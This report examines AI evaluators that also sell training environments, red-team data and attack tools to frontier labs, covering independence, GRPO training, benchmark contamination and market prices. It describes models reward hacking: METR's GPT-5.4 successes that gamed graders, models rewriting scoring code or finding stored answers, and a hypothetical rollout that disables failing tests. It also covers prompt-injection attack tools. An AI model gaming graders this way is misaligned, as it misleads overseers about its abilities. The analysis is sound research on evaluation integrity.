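# AI evaluators that also sell training environments, data and attack tools to AI labs

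## What AI evaluators do and what they sell for training

In May 2026 the security company Bugcrowd announced ExploitBench, a test of how far an AI model can get in using a known software flaw to take control of a computer. The same month it launched a product that AI developers use to train their models to find, exploit and fix software flaws. Bugcrowd (2026) said that leading providers of language models, which it did not name, were already using the product.

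One company therefore works as both an evaluator and a training supplier. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a lab's model and reports what the model can do or how it fails. The labs here are frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A training supplier sells a lab material for changing a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how the model responds. Much of what an evaluator builds to test a model can also be used to train one.

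### Who tests frontier models, and what a test yields

Labs test their own models extensively and invite outsiders to test them too. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists several of these outsiders and what each examines. SecureBio tests for biological risk. METR tests whether a model could automate AI research, copy itself beyond its developer's control or sabotage work, and Apollo Research looks for covert and deceptive behaviour. Pattern Labs, an Israeli company since renamed Irregular, tests whether models can evade detection, attack networks and exploit vulnerabilities. Gray Swan runs an online arena in which people try to make models break their rules. The list also includes two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Some of the companies have outside investors.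 Irregular, for example, raised $80 million in September 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*.

OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gives outside testers early versions of its models, sometimes with fewer safeguards, under non-disclosure agreements. It offers all of them compensation, either direct payment or free use of its models, and some decline. No payment depends on the result. OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, including a clause that makes the contract terms confidential. Where such a clause applies, the public learns only the financial details that a firm or lab chooses to announce.

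The simplest product of a test is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scored models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The scores reflected how far each model got between reaching the faulty code and running code of its own. Evaluators may also write a longer report, but most readers instead see a passage in the system card, the document in which a lab reports its tests of a model at release. That passage is often the lab's own summary of the evaluator's findings. OpenAI lets evaluators publish their own fuller reports after it reviews them for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have done so.

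A score also depends heavily on judgement. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, which measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task intended. After this review, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. More than half of the first estimate therefore depended on which successes the reviewers counted. An evaluator with a reason to please the lab could have counted more of them and reported a higher figure without making up any results.

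### Why others rely on the result

Without outside evaluators, companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", said Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, at a workshop recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). OpenAI says outside assessors protect it against self-confirmation. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, says they can help confirm whether a lab's internal tests measure what they should.

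Governments have a further reason to want trustworthy tests, because they have begun to write laws that depend on them. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a lack of deeper access to models for outside evaluators could undermine the aims of the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It adds that governments also buy these models, some for high-stakes uses, and need to know what they are getting. Evaluators also sell to private customers with the same need. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* promises documentation that will satisfy regulators and auditors.

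Comparing AI evaluators to auditors makes current evaluation look better than it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. It finds that even the best current assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries. Legislators and buyers give weight to statements in system cards even though the evaluators behind them are still settling their profession's rules.

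### Environments, adversarial data and automated attackers

Evaluators and training suppliers sell three main types of product. The largest market is for reinforcement-learning (RL) environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the lab adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts. A task is one instruction within it, together with a grader, which may be a program, a written rubric or another model. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at start-ups and labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a software project frozen while some of its tests fail. The task is to fix the bug, and the grader reruns the tests. Environments for office work are more elaborate. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments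 Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, describes one in which lawyers wrote a scenario based on a real project of theirs and outlined the relevant emails and files. Mercor then put this material into copies of Google's office programs and added tasks, with rubrics for grading the answers.

The buyer often receives all this as a container, a sealed package of software that runs the same way on any machine. The lab can use it as a test by recording the model's score, or as a training aid by using the score to update the model's weights. It can also keep the successful attempts and train a model to imitate them. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Suppliers do not always know how a customer uses their work, though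 some openly sell for both testing and training. *The security evaluation environment frontier labs actually need*, by the data vendor Turing, markets one catalogue of security tasks for both purposes. Each task returns a plain pass or fail and a finer score that suits training.

A cyber range is an environment that simulates a computer network so that people or models can practise attack and defence. Ranges began as practice grounds for human staff, and NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes them as safe and legal places to gain hands-on skills and test products. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026) offers hosted networks with dozens of ready-made scenarios, each with a known route to success. UK AISI credits the firm with building the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps advertises these ranges for evaluation, not for training models, though using them for training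 would be a short technical step. *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments*, from the US military's research agency DARPA, sets out a programme to build realistic networks and train AI agents to defend them.

The second type of product is adversarial data, the record of red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures. The data includes the attacks, the models' responses, and labels marking which attacks succeeded. Some of it comes from hired specialists and some from public contests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses one such contest, from which CAISI, UK AISI, Gray Swan and several labs published results together. Gray Swan draws on more than 15,000 red teamers and offers model builders transcripts, severity judgements and raw data on every attempt. A lab can use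 these records to measure how often its model failed and which attacks succeeded. The records also provide examples of what the model should have resisted, and Gray Swan offers its findings to safety teams for use in post-training, the later stage of training in which a lab shapes a model's behaviour. This offer does not establish that any particular lab has trained on the data.

Gray Swan trained an attacking model on strategies from its arena. It also sells Cygnal, a filter it trained on attacks that work against the latest models.

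The third type, an automated attack tool, is a program, usually itself a language model, that writes an attack, observes the response and tries again. The buyer gets either the software or the results of running it. Gray Swan sells one such tool, Shade, as software, and also offers to measure how much effort it takes to make a model misbehave and to compare successive versions of the model. These tools are useful for training because they can write new attacks fast enough to fill a training run, which people cannot. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal tool, not for sale, that found failures in existing models and then generated attacks to train a new one.

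### Capability, robustness and measurement

The word "security" covers both work in which the model is the attacker and work in which it is the target.

Training a capability means making a model better at a task. Bugcrowd's environments do this for five tasks: finding a flaw in source code, proving that an attacker could trigger it, using it to take control, patching it, and checking new code for further flaws. Patching is defensive work, but training it still adds a capability, and a model that has learned to find flaws so it can fix them has learned something an attacker could use.

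Training robustness means making the model harder to misuse or mislead. OpenAI's attacker model specialised in prompt injection, which is hiding instructions in material an AI system reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI reports that the new model resisted these attacks far better after being trained against them, and that its ordinary abilities were unaffected. The two kinds of training overlap even here, because OpenAI first had to train a model to be very good at attacking. It keeps that model separate from the ones it releases.

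Measurement doesn't change a model's weights, and the meaning of a result depends on whether the model is the attacker or the target. A high score on ExploitBench means the model is a capable attacker, while a high attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make a model break its rules, means it is a weak target. According to SecurityWeek, Irregular tests both how far attackers could misuse a model and how well the model withstands attacks on itself. Training of either sort can also make measurement less reliable. If a lab trains a model on a test's tasks, or on close variants, the score may rise through memory alone, an effect known as contamination. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators to prefer private or newly made tasks.

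The same type of product can serve different purposes. An environment can teach a model to break into a network or reward it for ignoring malicious instructions in an email. When a firm says only that it supplies "security data" or "environments" to a lab, outsiders cannot tell whether the product is meant to strengthen a dangerous skill, reduce a weakness or test the model.

### How testers came to sell training, 2024 to 2026

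Before 2024 the market for training data was mainly crowd workers who wrote sample answers or chose the better of two responses. Foody says the market turned to lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts around the start of that year. Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain trace the present wave to that model. Labs now needed many tasks with reliable graders. Security testers were still discussing how to design outside evaluations of AI. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, spoke on the subject in October 2024 at the workshop that Stanford HAI helped to organise. His company was then best known for programmes that reward hackers for reporting flaws.

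In 2025, demand for training environments spread from coding to ordinary office software. Established data vendors, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, began selling environments too, and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counted more than 35 companies founded to sell them. In September, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

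The security testing firm Bugcrowd entered this business through an acquisition. In November 2025 it bought Mayhem Security, a smaller testing firm that already provided RL environments to builders of language models. Mayhem's founders had built a system that finds and repairs software flaws automatically, and had won a US government contest with it in 2016. The product that Bugcrowd launched in May 2026 is based on Mayhem's technology, and SiliconANGLE (2026) described the move as aiming the same tools "upstream", at the labs.

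The wider market kept growing. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the investors in Bespoke Labs, whose environments both train and test agents. In October, Shao (2026) reported in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that Halluminate was selling finance environments to four leading US labs and bringing in revenue at a rate of tens of millions of dollars a year.

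### Two questions

Training revenue may compromise an evaluator's independence, and the products it sells may speed up the capabilities it measures. Either problem can exist without the other. An evaluator might report every finding honestly and still sell environments that make the next model better at hacking. Another might sell only data that makes models harder to mislead, adding nothing to any dangerous skill, and still have reason to go easy on its largest customer.

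Independence and capabilities also call for different evidence. The evidence on independence is in an evaluator's contracts, its ownership, and what it published or left out when a result was unwelcome. Measuring the effect on capabilities means looking at training runs to see how much a model gained from a supplier's material, and whether the lab could have got the same gain elsewhere. Separating a firm's testers from its sales staff might help its independence considerably, but it would not slow a model's progress at hacking. If every evaluator stopped selling training material, dozens of other suppliers would still be selling to the same labs, so the effect on capabilities would depend on how hard the evaluators' material is to replace.

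## How a test environment becomes a training signal

Suppose an evaluator has a task in which a model must repair a broken program by typing commands. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of such a task in the format of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work: a written instruction, the files the model will need, a reference solution, tests that grade the result, and a container in which everything runs.

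### One task, from container to weight update

The lab starts a fresh copy of the container and gives the model the instruction as its prompt. The model reads files, runs commands, looks at the output and edits the program until it finishes or runs out of time. This complete attempt is called a rollout. The grader then runs the tests and returns a score, here 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

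For a test, recording that score is enough. For training, the model makes many attempts at the same task, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. One common way to learn from the differences is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. For each rollout the lab calculates an advantage, a number for how much better or worse that rollout did than the others in its group. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the rule:

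Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the score of rollout i, and r is the set of scores for the whole group. If the model attempts the repair eight times and succeeds twice, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The lab then adjusts the weights to make the words and commands in the two successful rollouts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model.

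Every word in a rollout has the same advantage. If the model made three useless edits on its way to a correct repair, the update makes those edits slightly more likely too. If the model disabled the failing tests instead of fixing the program, and the grader returned a 1, that rollout would have the same +1.73 advantage as an honest success, and the update would make disabling tests slightly more likely.

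### Why the difficulty has to be right

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The lab has paid for eight rollouts without learning which way to move the weights.

| Successes in 8 rollouts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
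| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards a task when all of the model's attempts at it get the same score, and draws new tasks until it has a full batch. As a model improves, it passes more tasks on every attempt. Those tasks stop being useful for training, so the lab keeps needing new ones.

Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted even the hardest tasks to have a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If a model passes a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 64 independent rollouts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. With 128 rollouts it is about 92%, and with eight it is 15%. A lab that runs the same small number of rollouts for every task will therefore discard most of its hard tasks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes running more rollouts on harder tasks for this reason.

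A pass rate of zero may mean that the model cannot yet do the task, or that the task is impossible. One founder said that a buyer would want proof that a second person had solved the task without seeing the answer. Buyers still want some tasks that the model cannot yet do. One interviewee described a mix in which the model passes some tasks 0% of the time, some 5% and some 30%. After some training the 0% tasks become learnable, and once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, the lab might drop it.

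Wu and colleagues measured how much it helps to match the difficulty of training tasks to the model. They estimated how often a model passed each of 100 starting tasks, then had a language model rewrite each task to be harder, easier or just different, aiming for a pass rate of about 50%. Training on the resulting 100 environments raised the score of Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model, from 40.0% to 49.2% on one version of Terminal-Bench and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another. Rewriting every task by a fixed recipe instead gave at best 46.8% and 27.3%. Most of the gain came from having working environments at all, and adjusting the difficulty added about two points.

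Adjusting a task's difficulty requires knowing how often a current model passes it, which evaluators measure as part of their normal work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the people best at building training tasks are probably those who have created benchmarks that others use.

### Training on recorded successes

Fine-tuning a model to imitate successful rollouts requires only one good rollout per task, with no failures to compare it against. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, this method suits tasks where a good attempt is easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. One founder said labs behind the frontier tend to prefer it because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run and adding examples to a fine-tuning set is easy.

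The successful rollouts may come from the model itself, a stronger model or a person. Once the lab has them, it can train on them without the environment. An evaluator's log of a successful test run could therefore serve as training material even if the evaluator never handed over the container or the grader.

### What a seller has to change

A benchmark usually needs a lot of work before a lab can train on it, and most of that work goes into the grader. After a test, an evaluator can read suspicious attempts and correct the score, as METR's reviewers did for GPT-5.4. In training, the lab updates the weights after every batch, before anyone could read all the attempts, so the model will learn to use any loophole in the grader.

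NIST has collected examples of such loopholes in evaluations. METR saw models rewrite the scoring code or find a stored copy of the answer. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, found that agents were looking up the code's later history. When the evaluator Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

Builders check their graders with known solutions. For bugs from public software projects, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek applied the original programmers' fix and kept the environment only if at least one failing test then passed and no passing test then failed. Wu and colleagues required the reference solution to earn full marks, and they built roughly 200 environments to get 100 usable ones. These checks show that a grader accepts a correct answer, but not that it rejects every wrong one.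 A founder told Barber and Denain that suppliers need many rounds of revision to achieve that. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that inspects the internal state of the simulated software to further guard against reward hacking.

Training also takes far more tasks than testing. ExploitBench tests models on 41 security flaws, while DeepSeek trained on 24,667 coding tasks and 50,275 search tasks. For more general work, such as planning a trip within a budget, DeepSeek had a model generate environments and kept only the tasks that its own model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. An evaluator with a few hundred good test tasks can reach such numbers most quickly by writing variants of those tasks.

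Finally, every rollout in a group must start from the same state. If the first rollout leaves a repaired file behind, the second may succeed without doing anything, and comparing the two is pointless. Starting each rollout in a fresh container solves this for a single program, but a simulated company with email, databases and several machines is harder to reset, because the seller must provide a way to restore all of it exactly, thousands of times.

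### What training does to the score

Once a lab has trained on an evaluator's material, the evaluator's next score is harder to interpret. Contamination can come from identical items, similar tasks or a shared grader.

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on exact copies of half the questions from six benchmarks, together with worked answers from a stronger model. Its average score was 8.82 points higher than after fine-tuning on clean material alone. When they instead used the questions in a short run of GRPO, which scores the model's own attempts rather than giving it answers to copy, the result did not differ significantly from a clean run. Frontier labs train for much longer, so this is only weak evidence that their runs would show no effect.

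Wang and colleagues also tried ten methods of detecting contamination. Several worked reasonably well right after the fine-tuning but less well after a further run of GRPO, although the model kept much of its unearned gain. An outsider who examines only the finished model may therefore find no trace of contamination. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports a related effect for leaks early in training. The advantage from the leaked test almost vanished as training continued on fresh text, then returned in post-training, raising scores by as much as 4 points. GRPO also brought a small gain on tests that had not leaked.

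Exact copies of test items can end up in training data by accident. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything they train on. The reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported a score. The developers have since corrected the error.

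Similar tasks are harder to guard against, because a held-out test set, which is kept from the developer, protects only the tasks in it. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, into two halves. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half and tested it on the other, which it had not seen in any form. Its accuracy rose from 66% to as much as 88%, about the same as after training on exact copies. In a more realistic experiment, they added four rewritten versions of each question to a set of 10,000 training examples. Accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points across three models. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the similar items they had found in Olmo 3's data.

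These gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, although the comparison was weak for MuSR because the model did little better than chance on the related test. In programming, however, training on rewritten items from one benchmark raised the score on another from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model had learned something more general. All these experiments used fine-tuning rather than commercial RL environments, but they imply that an evaluator selling variants of its own test tasks could raise its customers' scores by a large margin even if it kept every test item secret.

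Using the same grader for training and testing can give misleading results even when the test tasks are new. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a cheap model to grade its answers against rubrics and a stronger one to check its progress. Both graders' scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. An evaluator using the training grader would have reported steady progress while the answers got worse. Leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

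A better grader makes fewer scoring mistakes, but it can't fix a flawed rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of rubric points newly gained during training that three leading models all rejected. With a weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake was giving credit to an answer that met only one of two requirements. But even after training with the strong grader, judges who worked without the rubric preferred the answers from before training. The rubrics rewarded completeness, and the model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less relevant. If an evaluator reuses a rubric that it has also sold, changing the grader will not reveal this problem.

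Choosing a different model as the grader does not always prevent bias either. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a model acting as a judge favours models trained on its output or on the output of a related model.

### Why the error is worse for robustness

Suppose an evaluator tests a model's hacking ability on 200 tasks, 50 of which resemble tasks the lab used in training. The model passes 80% of those 50 and 40% of the other 150, which makes 40 + 60 = 100 passes, so the evaluator reports 50%. That figure is correct for this set of tasks, and the model may have a real skill at the 50 familiar ones. But 40% is the better estimate for unfamiliar work, and a reader who sees only the 50% cannot calculate it. If the skill is dangerous, overestimating it at least leads to too much caution, but a customer buying the model to do the work would be disappointed.

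Now suppose the evaluator tests the model against 1,000 attacks. Of these, 900 resemble attacks that the lab trained the model to resist, and 1% of them succeed. The other 100 are new, and 20% of them succeed. The evaluator counts 9 + 20 = 29 successes and reports an attack success rate of 2.9%, which is about a seventh of the rate for new attacks.

The average is a poor guide here because attackers choose their attacks, and those who find that familiar attacks fail will move on to new ones. If each new attack has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. A reader who relied on the 2.9% figure would expect about 25%. The evaluator can also lower the reported rate, without any change in the model, by adding familiar attacks to the test. With 9,900 familiar attacks and the same 100 new ones, the rate would be 1.2%. Separate rates for familiar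 and new attacks would prevent this confusion, but the evaluator must know what the lab trained on to produce them.

### What labs learned from Chatbot Arena

Test data can reach labs without any sale. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes. Each visitor types a prompt and votes for the better of two answers from unnamed models. A lab that connects its own model to the site receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful preparation for new ones because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

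To estimate how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,300 steps each, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested the three models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

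| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Many of the team work at Cohere, which made the model in the experiment and enters its models in the ranking, so they had a commercial interest in the question.

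In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators objected to the 112% figure because the experiment used a static set of prompts and a model as judge, with no human votes, which they called unrepresentative of Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with the rankings from human voters. But that correlation describes how the two tests rank models in general, and it might not hold for a model that has just trained on Arena prompts. The experiment is good evidence that training on a test operator's data can greatly raise a model's score on a closely related test without making the model more knowledgeable, but it doesn't show how many places a model would gain on the live site.

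### What repeated testing gives away

An evaluator that keeps its tasks private still reveals something each time it publishes a result. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models to be good at everything that matters to society but can test only some of it. If it publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by concentrating on that list. If it picks tasks at random and keeps the choice secret until afterwards, the developer has reason to train more broadly, because any task might be chosen.

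Over many rounds this protection wears off, as the developer learns what kinds of task the evaluator tends to choose. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, out of N possible tasks, Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N)

where B is the largest difference in score that any two models could have on one task. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 revealed in each round, the fraction is 9% after ten rounds and 50% after a hundred. This is an upper limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller. By the same arithmetic, an evaluator that sold a lab 1,000 tasks of the kinds it tests would reveal as much in one delivery as in a hundred rounds of testing.

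Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier, since the variance of an average over k tasks is roughly proportional to 1/k. The other remedy is to keep adding tasks in areas that the evaluator has neglected. Truong and colleagues simulated both, using the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the evaluator added no new kinds of task, the loss grew throughout the 200 rounds, and grew faster if more tasks were revealed at a time. Adding new kinds of task made the loss decline after an initial rise. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default. Updating quickly is difficult in practice, and HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds every year.

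## Prices, demand and the firms that sell both

When Barber and Denain collected prices in January 2026, several of the people they interviewed said a training task usually cost $200 to $2,000. At those prices, a lab would pay between $200,000 and $2 million for 1,000 tasks. These sums help explain why companies that began by testing models now also sell training material.

### What labs pay

These figures come from a small, informal survey. Barber and Denain held calls with nine people and received written answers from nine more, who worked at frontier labs, younger AI developers known as neolabs, and start-ups that build environments. They did not name their interviewees, and some figures come from only one or two of them.

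A few very complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000. The simulated setting can cost extra. According to SemiAnalysis, a copy of an ordinary website sold for about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a program as complicated as Slack. Contracts often came to six or seven figures a quarter. A neolab researcher had seen some worth $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said seven figures or more was common.

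Later in 2026 Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gave a wider range of $50 to $10,000 per task in his talk for Sequoia Capital. He said that a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin. He gave $2,000 as an example price for a legal task and said that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. A lab buying that many at that price would spend $1.2 billion a year. Mercor's total revenue was then running at about $2 billion a year, so either most tasks cost much less or very few labs buy so many. Foody gave these figures as examples to potential customers, not as financial accounts.

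Other estimates of what labs spend are similar. 張 (2026), in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each frontier lab spends about $1 billion a year on training data made by people. Computing costs far more. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. A lab that saves $1,000 by buying a badly made task can therefore lose more than that in wasted computing.

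Labs pay extra to keep material from their rivals. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. To earn as much from non-exclusive deals, a supplier would have to sell the same tasks to four or five labs, and there are not many more frontier labs than that. Mercor assigns separate teams to build datasets that one customer will own, and it has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, particularly neolabs.

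If the supplier also tests models, training on material sold exclusively to one lab may raise that lab's score on similar tests without changing its rivals' scores. If every lab buys the material, all their scores may rise, so the ranking stays roughly right but each model looks better than it is.

### How much of the income would come from testing

A single employee of an environment start-up estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. If an evaluator's sales matched that ratio, and testing and training jobs were worth the same on average, testing would bring in about 9% of its revenue at 10 to one and 5% at 20 to one.

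This calculation does not describe any actual company. The employee was talking about the number of requests, not their value, and people who want a model tested may go to a different kind of firm. If each testing job were worth three times as much as a training job, testing would bring in between 13% and 23% of revenue.

Training is still likely to bring in more than evaluation, because it uses far more tasks. In August 2026 Halluminate, the start-up that sells finance environments, published a benchmark of 88 tasks based on real private-equity deals, with names removed. At $200 to $2,000 a task, 88 tasks would cost between $17,600 and $176,000. An order of 50,000 training tasks would cost $10 million even at the lower price.

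### Large revenues from a few labs

Halluminate had nine employees in October 2026, when its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that it was profitable and that four of the five leading closed-source US labs were paying customers. It has chosen to focus on those labs over other businesses for now. It first benchmarks models on financial work to find where they fail, then builds environments for those weaknesses. The best of the seven models in its August benchmark averaged 51%, so there were still many weaknesses for which it could sell environments. Wu estimates that the environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to remain useful for training.

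Fleet, a two-year-old start-up, sells copies of office programs such as Salesforce and Excel in which models learn to use the software. Its annualized revenue grew from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million by the following spring, a person with knowledge of its fundraising told The Information. Investors were then discussing a valuation of about $750 million. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Fleet's first customers were banks and insurers, and demand from frontier labs drove the later growth.

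OOAK, a Paris company that buys access to businesses' emails, chats and project files and turns them into environments, grew even faster. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, reported that the company had grown from three people in June to about 30 by December. Its customers are leading US labs, which it says it cannot name because of confidentiality agreements.

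| Company | Revenue at an annual rate | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Halluminate | tens of millions of dollars ("mid-eight figures") | from a quarter's revenue for work delivered and paid for |
| Fleet | over $60 million | last quarter multiplied by four |
| OOAK | over $100 million | average month of the last two, over a full year |

Each of the three may have earned less than that in a full year. Fleet's figure is equivalent to about $15 million in one quarter, and a single large order could account for much of OOAK's. If Halluminate was earning at a rate of $50 million a year, all of it in equal amounts from its four labs, each lab was paying about $12.5 million a year.

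Few companies seem to supply only training products. Halluminate and Fleet grew by serving labs that wanted to train models, but Halluminate also published its benchmark, and Sacra's *Labor and Distribution Edge over Fleet* lists evaluation tools and shared benchmarks among Fleet's products.

Firms in this trade commonly depend on a few labs. SemiAnalysis found in January 2026 that almost all the environment start-ups had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. It believes that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen of them, is often a new company's first customer, and wants many suppliers so that competition lowers prices. OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more, and it is building its own team to produce data.

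A founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently begun to do substantially more of this work themselves. Doing so saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their training plans private. Sacra's *Customers Fuel and Threaten Fleet* describes the labs as both Fleet's main source of growth and the customers most able to replace it.

A firm that sells both testing and training material could lose more revenue when one lab stops buying training material than it earns from all its testing. Suppose the firm earned 9% of its revenue from testing and the rest from training sales to four labs, each buying the same amount. If one lab stopped buying training material, the firm would lose about 23% of its revenue.

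Shao reports that the growing number of companies brokering data for labs has led to talk of a bubble. The labs' demand could also fall if their models can apply what they learn from one task to related work, because the labs might then need to buy fewer examples. OOAK's chief executive, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, who has an obvious interest in demand for data, argues that the leading models now perform so similarly that data will decide which labs pull ahead. He also predicts that more companies will want to train their own models.

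### Testing companies that turned to training

Patronus AI moved from testing to training by changing its own products, without an acquisition like Bugcrowd's. Anand Kannappan and Rebecca Qian, who had both worked at Meta, founded it in 2023 to evaluate AI systems. Two of its investors write in *The Infrastructure Layer That Defines What Frontier AI Can Do* (Solomon and Cahana, 2026) that the company later decided it could do more good by building simulations that improve the models. An earlier product, Generative Simulators, kept producing new tasks and ways of grading them, and TechIntelPro reported that Patronus aimed it at both model developers and businesses that build agents.

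Patronus AI's *Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World's Intelligence* similarly describes a shift from fixed evaluation datasets to environments where agents practise. In its June 2026 press release, Patronus AI (2026) called itself a leader in AI evaluation and offered its simulations for training, evaluating and improving AI systems. It also said it worked with most of the world's leading frontier labs and that its revenue had grown more than fifteenfold in a year.

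Glenn Solomon, one of the two investors, said that virtually every frontier lab was a customer and that demand for the simulated environments was nearly insatiable, according to Dina (2026), in *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents*. These statements establish that Patronus sells products for both purposes and has frontier labs as customers, but not which labs buy for training or how much of the growth came from those purchases.

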